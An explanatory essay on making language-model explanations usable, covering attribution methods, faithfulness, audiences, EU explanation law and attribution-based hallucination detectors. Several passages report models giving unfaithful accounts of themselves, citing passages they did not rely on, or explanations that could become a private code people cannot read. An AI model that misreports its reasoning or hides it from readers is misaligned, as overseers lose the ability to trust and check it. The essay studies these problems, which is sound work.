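# Making explanations of large language models usable

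## What does it mean to explain a language model, and when is an explanation usable?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to generate new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Explaining a language model means offering a reason for something it produced, such as which words in the question, training documents or internal computations led to the answer. Researchers call the field explainable AI (XAI), or interpretability when they are mainly interested in the computations inside the model. An explanation can take almost any form, including scores, examples and prose.

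A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, and each layer transforms them using weights, often many billions in total, whose values were set during training. The intermediate results are called activations. The model uses the last layer's results to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

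During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts a language model's weights to reduce its errors over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train the model further on chosen examples and with rewards for good outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the features a model learns this way as patterns discovered automatically rather than hand-coded. An engineer who wants to know why an ordinary program did something can read its code, but reading a model's weights gives almost no help, so explaining the model's output is a research problem.

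### Five explanations of one answer

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and gave it five passages from Wikipedia. The model answered that Heath Ledger does and cited passage 1, an extract from the article on Ledger that states this. There are at least five ways to explain that answer.

Input attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and reruns the model:

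score of a word = *p*(answer | full input) − *p*(answer | input without that word)

where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the answer. If the answer becomes much less probable once "Ledger" disappears from passage 1, then "Ledger" gets a high score. An input of 500 words needs 500 extra runs, so many methods use gradients instead, which estimate from a single pass forward and back through the model how sensitive the answer is to each word. The result is usually a heat map over the text. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also describes versions that score pairs of words or phrases. Such a method could link the film's title in the question to the same title in the passage, a connection that single-word scores miss.

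The answer may come more from training than from the passage, since the web has many articles about this film. A second kind of explanation traces an output back to training examples. An influence function estimates how the model's loss on one example (a measure of how badly it predicts that text) would change if a training example had more or less weight. A method that needs less computation looks for training texts whose activations resemble those of the answer, but it can miss the real cause. In a toy example from *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to use explanations, a model may have learned to add 100 and 100 from "1+1=2" and "2+2=4", even though the similarity measure rates the sums as quite different.

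Other methods examine the model's internal components. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from the activations. For the Joker answer, a developer might train one to distinguish answers taken from a passage from those reproduced from training. Single units inside a model are often hard to interpret because one unit can respond to several unrelated things; Geva and colleagues found in 2021 that the units they studied had an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns each. To address this, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a clear meaning. They can then test a feature by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. Wu and colleagues describe a model that would normally continue the numbers from 1 to 10 with more numbers,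 but wrote "AGACCAGAGAGAC" when researchers turned up a feature labelled "DNA".

The fourth kind is the model's own written reasoning. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Here it might read, "The question concerns the 2008 film, passage 1 names Ledger as the Joker, so the answer is Ledger." Developers can also ask for a justification after the answer, but only reasoning written first can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the text from which the model generates it. Sun notes that researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to make models more accurate, and their value as explanations was a separate matter.

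The citation is the last of the five kinds of explanation and the one most familiar to most users. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for relevant passages, adds them to the model's input and has the model mark which passage each sentence came from.

The methods also differ in the access they need. Gradients, influence functions, probes, sparse autoencoders and steering are white-box methods, which require the model's weights or activations. Written reasoning and citations are black-box methods, which only require sending a question and reading the reply. Word deletion is also black-box if the reply includes probabilities.

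### Faithful, plausible, useful

Sun separates three qualities that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing and understandable the explanation seems to a reader. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is whether it helps someone achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the other two, and the Joker question provides an example of each.

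Khan and Bhuyan's experiment produced an explanation that was plausible but little else. One of the five passages was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode, which the model had not cited. They copied four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of that summary and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary. A reader who skims the summary will find the right name in it, but a careful reader will find only a plot summary with a stray fragment at the end, and no real evidence about the film.

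Other claims showed the same effect. With the same procedure, the citation followed the planted words for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of the claims tested on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9 percent on a fourth set drawn from web pages. Without the four planted words the rate is zero by construction, because removing them restores the original input exactly and the model always chose its most probable token. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, switched citations about as often as the original model. The experiment could detect a difference of roughly seven percentage points, so a smaller effect of that training remains possible.

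This evidence is open to dispute because the doctored passage now contains a piece of the claim, and the model may have been responding to it. But the Ledger article, with the full statement, was still in the input. It seems fair to conclude that overlapping words can lead the model to cite a passage, though the test gives less direct evidence about what led to the answer. The model is also small, at seven billion weights. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which devised the test, used the 104-billion-weight Command R+ and conjectured that citations attached after the fact are common. The rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, since neither model is close to them.

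An explanation can be faithful but unusable. A printout of every activation the model computed while answering would reflect the process exactly, but it wouldn't help anyone wondering about the Joker. Less extreme cases occur in research. In a natural language autoencoder, a recent method, one network describes a model's activations in words and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the descriptions could in principle turn into a private code that the second network decodes perfectly but no person can read. The opposite failure is also possible, where a fluent description, such as one saying that the model decided to soften bad news, does not match what happened inside the model.

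An explanation can be useful without being faithful or convincing, for example when another program uses it. Suppose the company behind a chatbot keeps its weights secret. A developer could run the Joker question and the chatbot's answer through a small open model, compute word scores there, and feed the scores to a classifier that flags likely errors. Wu and colleagues built a similar detector for ChatGPT's answers, and it identified wrong answers better than chance. The scores came from a different model, so they are hardly a faithful account of how ChatGPT reached its answers, and a list of average scores by part of speech would convince no reader.

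Mixed cases are probably more common in practice. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct but unfaithful when a model recalls an answer from its training data and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it. Such a citation is good enough for someone who only wants to check that Ledger played the Joker, because the cited article confirms it. But it is a problem for a company whose chatbot is meant to answer from a policy manual. If the model never relied on the manual, it may keep giving the old answer after the company changes the manual, and the company could not have foreseen this from the citations.

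Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can look up a model's true reasons and compare them with an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose 2020 paper much of this literature follows in separating faithfulness from plausibility, hold that faithfulness comes in degrees, and researchers disagree about how to assess it. One minimal requirement, which goes back to Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, is that a method's explanation should change when someone randomises the model's weights. If it stays the same, the method cannot be explaining that model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more demanding requirement, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Someone who has read the citation to the Ledger article would expect the model to change its answer or decline to give one if that article were missing. If the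 model still answers "Heath Ledger", the citation has misled them. Under this definition, faithfulness is quite close to usefulness, at least for anyone whose decision depends on what the model will do next.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit explanations that models write about themselves. These tests usually rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers and different explanations on two runs with the same input, so a single run provides little evidence. The paper argues that faithfulness tests should take this variation into account. How to measure any of the three qualities well is still an open question.

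### From explanation to use

Wu and colleagues argue that researchers have produced many methods for generating explanations but have paid too little attention to using them, which they call "the last mile". Part of the problem is that the tools were not designed around their users' needs. The survey defines usable XAI in two parts. The first is using explanations to improve language models and other AI systems, either by locating faults or by raising qualities such as accuracy, fairness and controllability. The second is using language models to improve explanations, for instance by turning numerical scores into readable language or by standing in for human annotators. The survey sorts the work into ten strategies.

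| Aim | Strategy | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Attribution | Score the input words to spot wrong or invented answers |
| Better models | Interpreting components | Work out what internal parts do, then edit or control them |
| Better models | Sample-based debugging | Trace an output to the training examples behind it |
| Better models | Trustworthiness and alignment | Look inside the model for security, privacy, bias, toxicity and honesty problems |
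| Better models | Explainable prompting | Have the model write out its steps before answering |
| Better models | Knowledge-augmented prompting | Supply retrieved documents for the model to answer from |
| Better models | Data augmentation | Use explanations to create better training data, often for smaller models |
| Better explanations | User-friendly explanations | Have a language model put technical findings into plain words |
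| Better explanations | Interpretable system design | Have a language model suggest readable concepts or split a task into visible steps |
| Better explanations | Emulating humans | Let a language model replace the people who write or rate explanations |

This definition is broad. Written reasoning qualifies because it tends to raise accuracy, and retrieval qualifies because it supplies current facts, but both can provide these benefits without anyone learning why the model gave its answer. For example, adding the Ledger article to the input may well help a model answer the Joker question correctly even if nobody opens the citation.

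*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) ties the idea more closely to a decision. It defines interpretability work as actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability itself. An action is a decision people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. This last condition matters most because it rules out explanations that accompany a decision somebody was going to make anyway. A detector that automatically reads word scores fits the survey's definition directly, but it meets this one through the developer's decision to install it. Making an explanation more readable does not make it actionable unless somebody then does something different.

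Orgad and colleagues grade actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Geva and colleagues' 2021 account describes certain layers as a kind of memory, with keys that match patterns and values that affect the output. It recommended no specific action, and Orgad and colleagues place it low on both scales. Later researchers used it to build and test methods for editing individual facts in a model, and those methods score high on both. *How Do LLMs Cite?* offers a fairly concrete action for citations. It looks for the components involved in citing and manipulates them to produce missing citations and suppress spurious ones.

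By their account, a successful method should also beat standard alternatives such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little more. Together with the survey's wider view of who can use an explanation, this suggests a working definition of a usable explanation as one that lets a particular person or system make a better decision than they would without it. The word "particular" is needed because the audiences Orgad and colleagues list, including developers, clinicians, ordinary users and auditors, have different decisions to make. The citation to the Ledger article helps a user decide whether to believe one answer, although a web search would do that too. An auditor deciding whether the system's citations are honest in general would learn almost nothing from that citation, and much more from Khan and Bhuyan's planted words.

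Not everyone accepts that research should be judged by this standard. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, has defended curiosity-driven work because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Geva's account of memory, which led to fact editing, is fairly good evidence for his view. Orgad and colleagues mostly agree with Bau. They ask the field to keep track of what its insights make possible, but they accept that some work will have no immediate application.

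The word "actionable" also has an older meaning in this literature, which can cause confusion. In research on automated decisions about people, an explanation was actionable if it told a person what to change to get a different outcome. For example, someone refused a loan might learn that they would have been approved with a higher income. The applicant would act by changing their own circumstances, and the lender's model could stay the same.

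## Why do many explanations go unused?

Explanations often go unused because they were designed for a different decision from the one the recipient faces. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) reports that most explanation tools in use serve AI engineers rather than end users, and that developers tend to design explanations for people like themselves. It describes systems that gave users information they could already guess, could not use, or found too much work to verify.

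### Different people, different decisions

Orgad and colleagues list the audiences for interpretability research, with an example of how each might use it. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list. The table combines both lists.

| Audience | Possible action | What Orgad and colleagues would give them | What Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues would give them |
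|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Select training data; strengthen or remove a behaviour | Analysis of single data points; ways to change behaviour | Scores for each token, activations, traces of internal computation |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors | No separate entry |
| Domain experts, such as clinicians | Check the reasoning; adjust how they work | Explanations in the terms of their field | A clear rationale, causes, a sign of uncertainty |
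| End users | Trust or override an answer | A broad rationale in everyday terms; controls over the model | A simple account in lay language |
| Policymakers, regulators and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system | Logs, reproducible justifications, what would have changed the outcome |

The lists disagree about the last group, probably because its members do two different jobs. A regulator deciding whether a type of system may stay on the market needs a summary of how such systems perform overall. An auditor investigating a complaint needs the record of one decision and a way to reproduce it.

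Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, describe an imaginary case that shows why one output cannot serve everybody. An urgent-care clinic has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. At first it uses a simple score:

score = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (age over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

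An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Each bracket counts as 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, and patients who score 2 or more go to cardiology. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5 while the troponin result is pending. When the result comes back raised, the score rises to 2.5 and the patient goes to cardiology. Any staff member can explain why and work out what would have happened if the result had been normal.

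The clinic later adds a chatbot. Given the same information, it recommends cardiology, citing the patient's age and ECG and treating troponin as uncertain. The physician asks what it would recommend if only the troponin result changed from raised to normal. The chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture and that it would probably still recommend cardiology.

This reply may be enough for the patient, who mainly wants to know in plain words why a cardiologist should see them. The physician needs to know how much the advice depends on the blood test, which the reply does not show. A developer who wonders why troponin counted for so little would want word scores or activations from many similar cases. An auditor might suspect that the chatbot relies too heavily on patients' demographic details, but could not check this from one patient's rationale. A regulator would want to know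 how often the system sends the wrong people home. A document that answered all of these questions would be far too long for the patient.

The scene is invented, so it isn't evidence of how current chatbots behave, and a good chatbot might answer the troponin question precisely. The physician could also rerun the case with a normal troponin result and compare the two recommendations, which is simpler than any explanation method. But the physician can't learn much about the next patient from one rerun, whereas the score gives a troponin result the same weight every time. The score is therefore easier to check, though not necessarily more accurate.

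### Barriers between the laboratory and the user

An explanation method can suit its audience but never reach them. Orgad and colleagues attribute this partly to incentives. Conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring them to show a practical use, and reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". Other machine learning researchers face similar incentives, but they usually have to show gains on an established benchmark, whereas interpretability has no such agreed standards.

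Researchers often test explanations in settings that are too simple. Many studies of a model's internal workings use small models and examine the prediction of a single token. A chatbot's summary of a contract has hundreds of tokens, each dependent on the ones before it, so a finding about one token may not apply to the whole summary.

Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods with each other and leave out ordinary alternatives. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering models, included prompting and further training, and these often beat the interpretability methods. An engineer who can get the same result by rewording a prompt has little reason to learn an interpretability method, which requires a good knowledge of the model's internals and of specialised software.

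Most of the methods are also white-box, meaning they require access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply them to the leading companies' closed models. Yet concern about powerful models motivates much of the research. The companies' own staff can use these methods. For example, Anthropic's researchers analysed internal activations during a safety audit of Claude in 2025. But if the clinic's chatbot runs on another company's servers, neither the physician nor an independent auditor can analyse its activations. The barriers reinforce each other, because researchers get no reports of where a method fails if nobody deploys it.

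The figures behind this diagnosis are weak. For 21.8 percent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. That is a low threshold, and the reviewers were judging the papers, not checking whether anyone had used the results. The share across the field could be higher, because authors who submit to such a workshop probably care about applications more than most, or lower, because its reviewers had a particular reason to look for this fault.

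Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues of how other researchers cite interpretability papers. The papers do get cited, but most of the citations do not credit them with changing a model's training, architecture or evaluation. But citations only record influence on published research. An engineer who fixes a product with a published method may never write about it, and an idea that other researchers cite only as a concept can lead to a practical tool years later, as Geva's account of memory did. Neither figure is compared with one from another field, so they cannot show that interpretability results go unused more often than other research. AxBench seems better evidence, at least for steering, because it tested whether a developer would do better with an ordinary method.

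Wu and colleagues describe a further barrier, a conflict between automation and human engagement. Better research habits would not remove it. People have to decide what an explanation should show and then check it for faults, but organisations use AI largely to save people's time. If a system gives 1,000 answers a day and each explanation takes a minute to read, reading them all takes almost 17 hours.

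The time spent inspecting an explanation is easier to justify when one inspection affects many answers. A developer who traces an error to a bad batch of training data can improve later answers, while a user who studies a citation has checked only one. Reading explanations only for doubtful answers would also save time, but something has to identify those answers first. Having language models do some of the inspection, as Wu and colleagues suggest, saves time only if people do not have to check those models just as closely.

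### Practical results or curiosity

Orgad and colleagues want the field to reward actionable work, partly because acting on a finding helps show whether it is true as well as useful. A pattern that a researcher finds inside a model may be an artefact of the analysis. That is less likely if somebody acts on the finding and the model changes as predicted.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and colleagues made a related case in 2025 for "pragmatic" interpretability. They recommend working on specific problems, using smaller proxy tasks to check quickly whether an approach is working, instead of only trying to reverse-engineer models. They differ from Orgad and colleagues over what should count as a practical result. Orgad and colleagues count improvements in both safety and performance, and they place Nanda's group among researchers who think safety is the only goal that matters. Some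 researchers regard better performance as a hazard, since the insights behind it could also speed up the development of dangerous systems.

The history of induction heads supports Bau's case for curiosity-driven research. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Researchers described them in 2021 and 2022 as part of an explanation of how models learn from examples in a prompt. The finding later influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model. A reviewer in 2021 who insisted on a tested application might well have rejected the work.

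However, such histories cover selected successes, so they do not show how many exploratory projects led nowhere or whether more practical work would have reached the same ideas. Bau differs from Orgad's group mostly over how much weight practical results should carry, and the evidence does not settle that question. Bau's argument is a good reason to fund research without an obvious application, but not for a clinic to adopt a method that nobody has tested on a decision like its own.

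### Explaining the system around the model

Ehsan and Riedl doubt that explaining a model's internals is the right goal for people without technical training. They imagine a student, Nadeem, who uses ChatGPT for homework. Even if researchers could tell Nadeem exactly what activates neuron 2142, he would not know how to use ChatGPT any better. They would rather explain the people, data and software around the model.

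In another of their examples, a salesman called Aziz uses an AI tool that suggests a price for a client. The tool lists the main factors behind its suggestion, including sales targets and what other clients pay. Aziz offers that price, but the client finds it too high and walks out. The list of factors may have been accurate, but it left out what his colleagues knew. More than 65 percent of them had rejected the tool's recommendation, and a director had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Ehsan and Riedl propose attaching notes to each recommendation that record who did what with it, when and why, which they call social transparency. This approach works with both closed and open models. They cite a study of AI users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare in which such notes helped people to judge how far to trust the AI and to challenge its advice.

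They also want designers to tell users where a system's assumptions may not hold, for example when people in South Asia use a system trained on North American data.

Much of this is ordinary record-keeping, which is an advantage if it improves decisions with fewer resources than a technical method would need. But colleagues can all make the same mistake, and writing the notes takes some of the time the tool was supposed to save. Someone using a chatbot alone has no colleagues' notes to read. Nor would a developer learn from the notes why the tool sets its prices too high.

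Pafla and colleagues criticise looking inside the model for a different reason. Researchers who do this build a simplified substitute for the model, and often supply its concepts themselves. The label "DNA" on a sparse autoencoder's feature, for instance, is a person's name for a pattern of numbers. Pafla and colleagues accept that such substitutes can help with analysis and debugging, but they would reserve the word "explainable" for systems whose behaviour people can probe and correct while they work, as the clinic's staff can with the score. This demanding standard suits the clinician better than the developer, who may need only a roughly labelled feature to start looking for a fault.

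### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a right to explanation, and its current wording appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system must provide these explanations, but it may know very little about how the model works.

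In December 2026 this right has no practical effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with no exception for Article 86. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's presentation on its original proposal, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 places no obligations on anyone before then. The final regulation postpones the same rules, so this reasoning should still hold. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one had appeared by that update.

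The right will still have gaps after December 2027. The Act will cover systems already on the market by that date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system sold before the deadline could stay outside the Act indefinitely.

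For now, the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, and it requires safeguards such as the right to human intervention. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 15 to an automated credit check in Austria. It ruled that the person could demand an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that Article 86 will remain secondary to the GDPR right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right.

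An employer that uses a language model to rank job applicants needs only its own records to explain the system's role, since those records can establish who saw the ranking and whether they could overrule it. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. Most applicants would learn little from scores for the words in their CV, and an employer that rents a closed model cannot use white-box methods. The model could write a readable rationale, but if it is unfaithful, the employer may give reasons that had nothing to do with the ranking. That would be a poor answer under the GDPR ruling, which concerns the procedure actually applied.

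Regulators face a larger problem when they want proof about a whole system, such as proof that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Orgad and colleagues consider it largely unsolved whether interpretability can credibly support such claims, even when the model's weights are public.

The employer could make its task easier by using the model only to extract facts from each CV, such as years of experience, and ranking the applicants with a fixed rule like the clinic's score. In 2025, Prenosil and colleagues built a similar system that combined GPT-4 with rule-based software to extract clinical data. Orgad and colleagues say its transparency let radiologists use it confidently while keeping oversight, though this does not mean their decisions improved. The model could still misread a CV, but an applicant could compare the extracted facts with their own CV and point out the mistake.

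## Can the parts of the input that drove an answer show whether it is right?

If a model misreads a CV, a heat map over the text might show that it took a figure from the wrong line. Developers hope to use the scores behind such heat maps, called input attribution scores, to decide which answers to accept. This only works if the scores reflect what the model relied on, and if errors usually come from relying on the wrong text.

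### How attribution methods work

In an invented example, a prompt contains the phrase "capital of France" and a model gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.90. Without "France" the probability falls to 0.10, and without "capital" it falls to 0.40. Attribution by removal, the word-deletion method described earlier, subtracts each new probability from the original, so "France" scores 0.80 and "capital" scores 0.50. The scores add up to 1.30, more than the 0.90 they are meant to explain, because removing either word also removes the effect the two have together, which is then counted twice. Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If two passages both state that Paris is the capital, removing either one may change nothing, so both score about zero.

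Gradient methods don't remove anything. They measure how quickly the answer's probability changes as a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, changes slightly. A common version multiplies this gradient by the embedding:

score of word *n* = (∂*p*/∂**x**ₙ) · **x**ₙ

where **x**ₙ is the word's embedding. The weakness is that a gradient only describes very small changes. If the model is already almost certain of "Paris", a slight change to "France" hardly affects the probability, and the word can get a low score although the answer would collapse without it.

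Integrated gradients address this by starting from an empty baseline, such as an input made entirely of padding tokens. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in *m* equal steps and averages the gradients along the way:

score of word *n* = (**x**ₙ − **x′**ₙ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*f*/∂**x**ₙ, with each gradient taken at **x′** + (*k*/*m*)(**x** − **x′**)

Here **x′** is the baseline, *k* runs from 1 to *m*, and *f* is the output to explain, such as the answer's probability. With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between *f* on the real input and *f* on the baseline. A different baseline can give different scores.

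Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. A word's score is the average change from adding it to every possible subset *S* of the other words:

score of word *n* = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *n*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*N* is the number of words and *v*(*S*) is the answer's probability when only the words in *S* are present. The factor in front gives equal weight to every order in which the words could be added. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.05 with neither word, 0.40 with only "France", 0.10 with only "capital", and 0.90 with both. "France" adds 0.35 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, an average of 0.575. "Capital" adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, an average of 0.275. The two scores total 0.85, which equals the rise from 0.05 to 0.90.

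That fairness takes a lot of computation. The table shows how much for a prompt of 20 words and an answer of 100, using the formulas in Wu and colleagues' survey. A forward pass is one run of the model, and a backward pass computes the gradients.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 20 (one per input word) | 0 |
| Gradient times embedding | 1 | 100 (one per output word) |
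| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 1,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 (2²⁰ subsets) | 0 |

In practice, Shapley methods sample only some of the subsets. Other methods, such as LIME, run the model on a limited number of altered inputs and fit a simple model to the results.

### Answers longer than a word

Most of these methods were designed for classification, where a model chooses from a fixed list of labels. In a written answer, every output word has its own set of scores for the input, so a method has to combine them. A plain average works badly because, as Wu and colleagues note, output words such as "the" and "is" often have much larger scores than words that carry meaning.

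In their own case studies, they rescale the scores for each output word and set the small ones to zero. They then compute a "density" for each input word by dividing the sum of its scores by (Σ *a*⁵)^(1/5), where *a* is each score. An input word that affects only one output word gets a density of 1, however strong the effect, while one that affects ten output words equally gets about 6.3. The measure therefore favors words with broad influence, which could be a drawback when the error is one wrong date.

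A harder problem is that the scores depend on the answer's exact wording, while users care about its meaning. Suppose removing a word from a film review makes a model switch from "it is a positive review" to "the audience thinks the movie is great". The removed word gets a high score because the first sentence has become less probable, even though the verdict is the same. A developer could generate several answers with and without each word and have another model judge whether the meaning changed, but this would multiply the computation needed. The survey leaves the problem to future work.

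The words a model has already written also complicate explanations, because they become part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a developer who wants to know why a summary contains an invented fact. The developer scores how much each token in the source document and the summary so far contributed to the invented word. The scores correctly show which tokens helped to predict that word, but some of them may be the model's own earlier words, so the scores may not show what in the source led to the error. The paper calls the mistake of assuming that they do the "self-attribution fallacy". The developer should decide beforehand whether to explain one token or the whole summary, and which parts of the input can receive credit.

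The same pattern may help detect errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) scores meaningful fragments instead of single words. Its method attributed hallucinations, meaning statements that the supplied text does not support, more to the model's previous fragment, and supported statements more to the supplied text.

### From scores to a verdict

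Wu and colleagues propose a general pipeline for judging answers with attribution. It computes a map of scores between input and output, turns the map into a short list of features, and trains a small classifier on those features to predict whether the model behaved properly. They tried it in two case studies.

One experiment used MultiRC, a reading test where each question requires several sentences of a paragraph and people have marked the sentences that matter. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, answered 950 questions. The pipeline selected the sentences with the highest attribution scores and gave them, together with the answer, to a small language model trained to predict whether the answer was correct. This classifier reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 71.5. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50.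 The classifier scored 63.4 with the full paragraph and 73.1 with the human-selected sentences.

Attribution came close to human selection here, which is encouraging, but the test set had only 190 questions. The study also did not try a simpler way of choosing sentences, such as picking those that share the most words with the question and answer. The gain over the full paragraph shows that a small classifier benefits from a shorter text, but attribution may not be needed to produce that text.

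The other case study is the detector for ChatGPT's answers described earlier, which computes scores on a small open model and averages them by part of speech. The study used 632 answers and held out a fifth for testing. The published results do not support the survey's claim that the detector sets a new benchmark by being competitive with FacTool, a fact-checking tool that uses GPT-4.

The difficulty is that about 88 percent of the test answers must have been hallucinated. A detector that flags answers at random has a precision (the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated) equal to the share of hallucinations in the data, and the random detector's precision was 88.4 percent. Flagging every answer would therefore give an accuracy of about 88 percent and an F1 score of about 94 (F1 combines precision with recall, the share of hallucinations caught). No detector in the study did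 as well on either measure.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of hallucinated answers that a detector flags and the share of sound answers that it does not flag. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which tests whether models can identify which supplied information influenced them, uses it for a similar reason, since a model that always reports influence, or never does, scores exactly 50 percent.

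The survey does not report balanced accuracy, but it can be calculated from the published figures. Of every 1,000 test answers, about 884 were hallucinated and 116 were sound. The Vicuna version caught 74.2 percent of the hallucinations, or 656. Its precision was 90.15 percent, so it flagged 728 answers, 72 of them sound. It therefore passed 44 of the 116 sound answers, or 38 percent. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 74 and 38 percent, which is 56 percent. The table repeats the calculation for the other detectors, including Vectara's, which uses a small trained model.

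| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.4 | 50.3 | 64.1 | 50.6 | 50 |
| Flag everything (calculated) | 88.4 | 100 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 50 |
| Vectara | 90.3 | 60.5 | 72.4 | 59.5 | 55 |
| Attribution, Vicuna | 90.2 | 74.2 | 81.4 | 70.2 | 56 |
| Attribution, Mistral | 88.7 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 69.6 | 51 |
| FacTool | 95.3 | 72.9 | 82.6 | 73.0 | 73 |

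The attribution detectors matched FacTool on F1 mainly because they flagged about three-quarters of all answers, and most answers were bad. Flagging answers at random at the same rate as the Mistral version would have given an F1 of 81.0, compared with its 81.3. FacTool was much better at recognising sound answers, which matters to anyone who wants to use the answers that pass. The test set contained only about 15 sound answers, so all these estimates are rough. The attribution method might do better on a more even mix of sound and bad answers, but this study is very weak evidence that it works.

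Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *TPA*, a close successor. They divide the probability of each output token among seven sources, including the question, the retrieved passages, the answer so far and the layers thought to store learned facts. They then average these shares by part of speech to get 126 features, and train a classifier on them to detect hallucinations. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved text, the classifier's AUC ranged from 79 to 91 across five open models. It beat the strongest rival tested on four of the models and roughly tied with it on the fifth. AUC does not depend on the share of hallucinations, so flagging everything would not produce these results.

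The features would not help a person judge an answer, though. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, hallucinations tended to occur when the model's final normalisation step contributed much of the probability of numerals, but in the 13-billion version the same pattern indicated a sound answer. A developer has to train a new detector for each model and needs access to the model's weights. Lu and colleagues' implementation takes about 20 seconds per answer.

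A strong language model that compares the answer with the retrieved text may do better. Lu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to label the answers of the newest model they studied, and checked its labels against human ones on 450 answers from the smaller Llama 2. Claude reached an F1 of 83, while their detector reached 72 on answers from the same model and dataset. They did not intend this as a comparison, and Claude is a far larger model, but a developer who can afford the extra call has little reason to prefer the detector.

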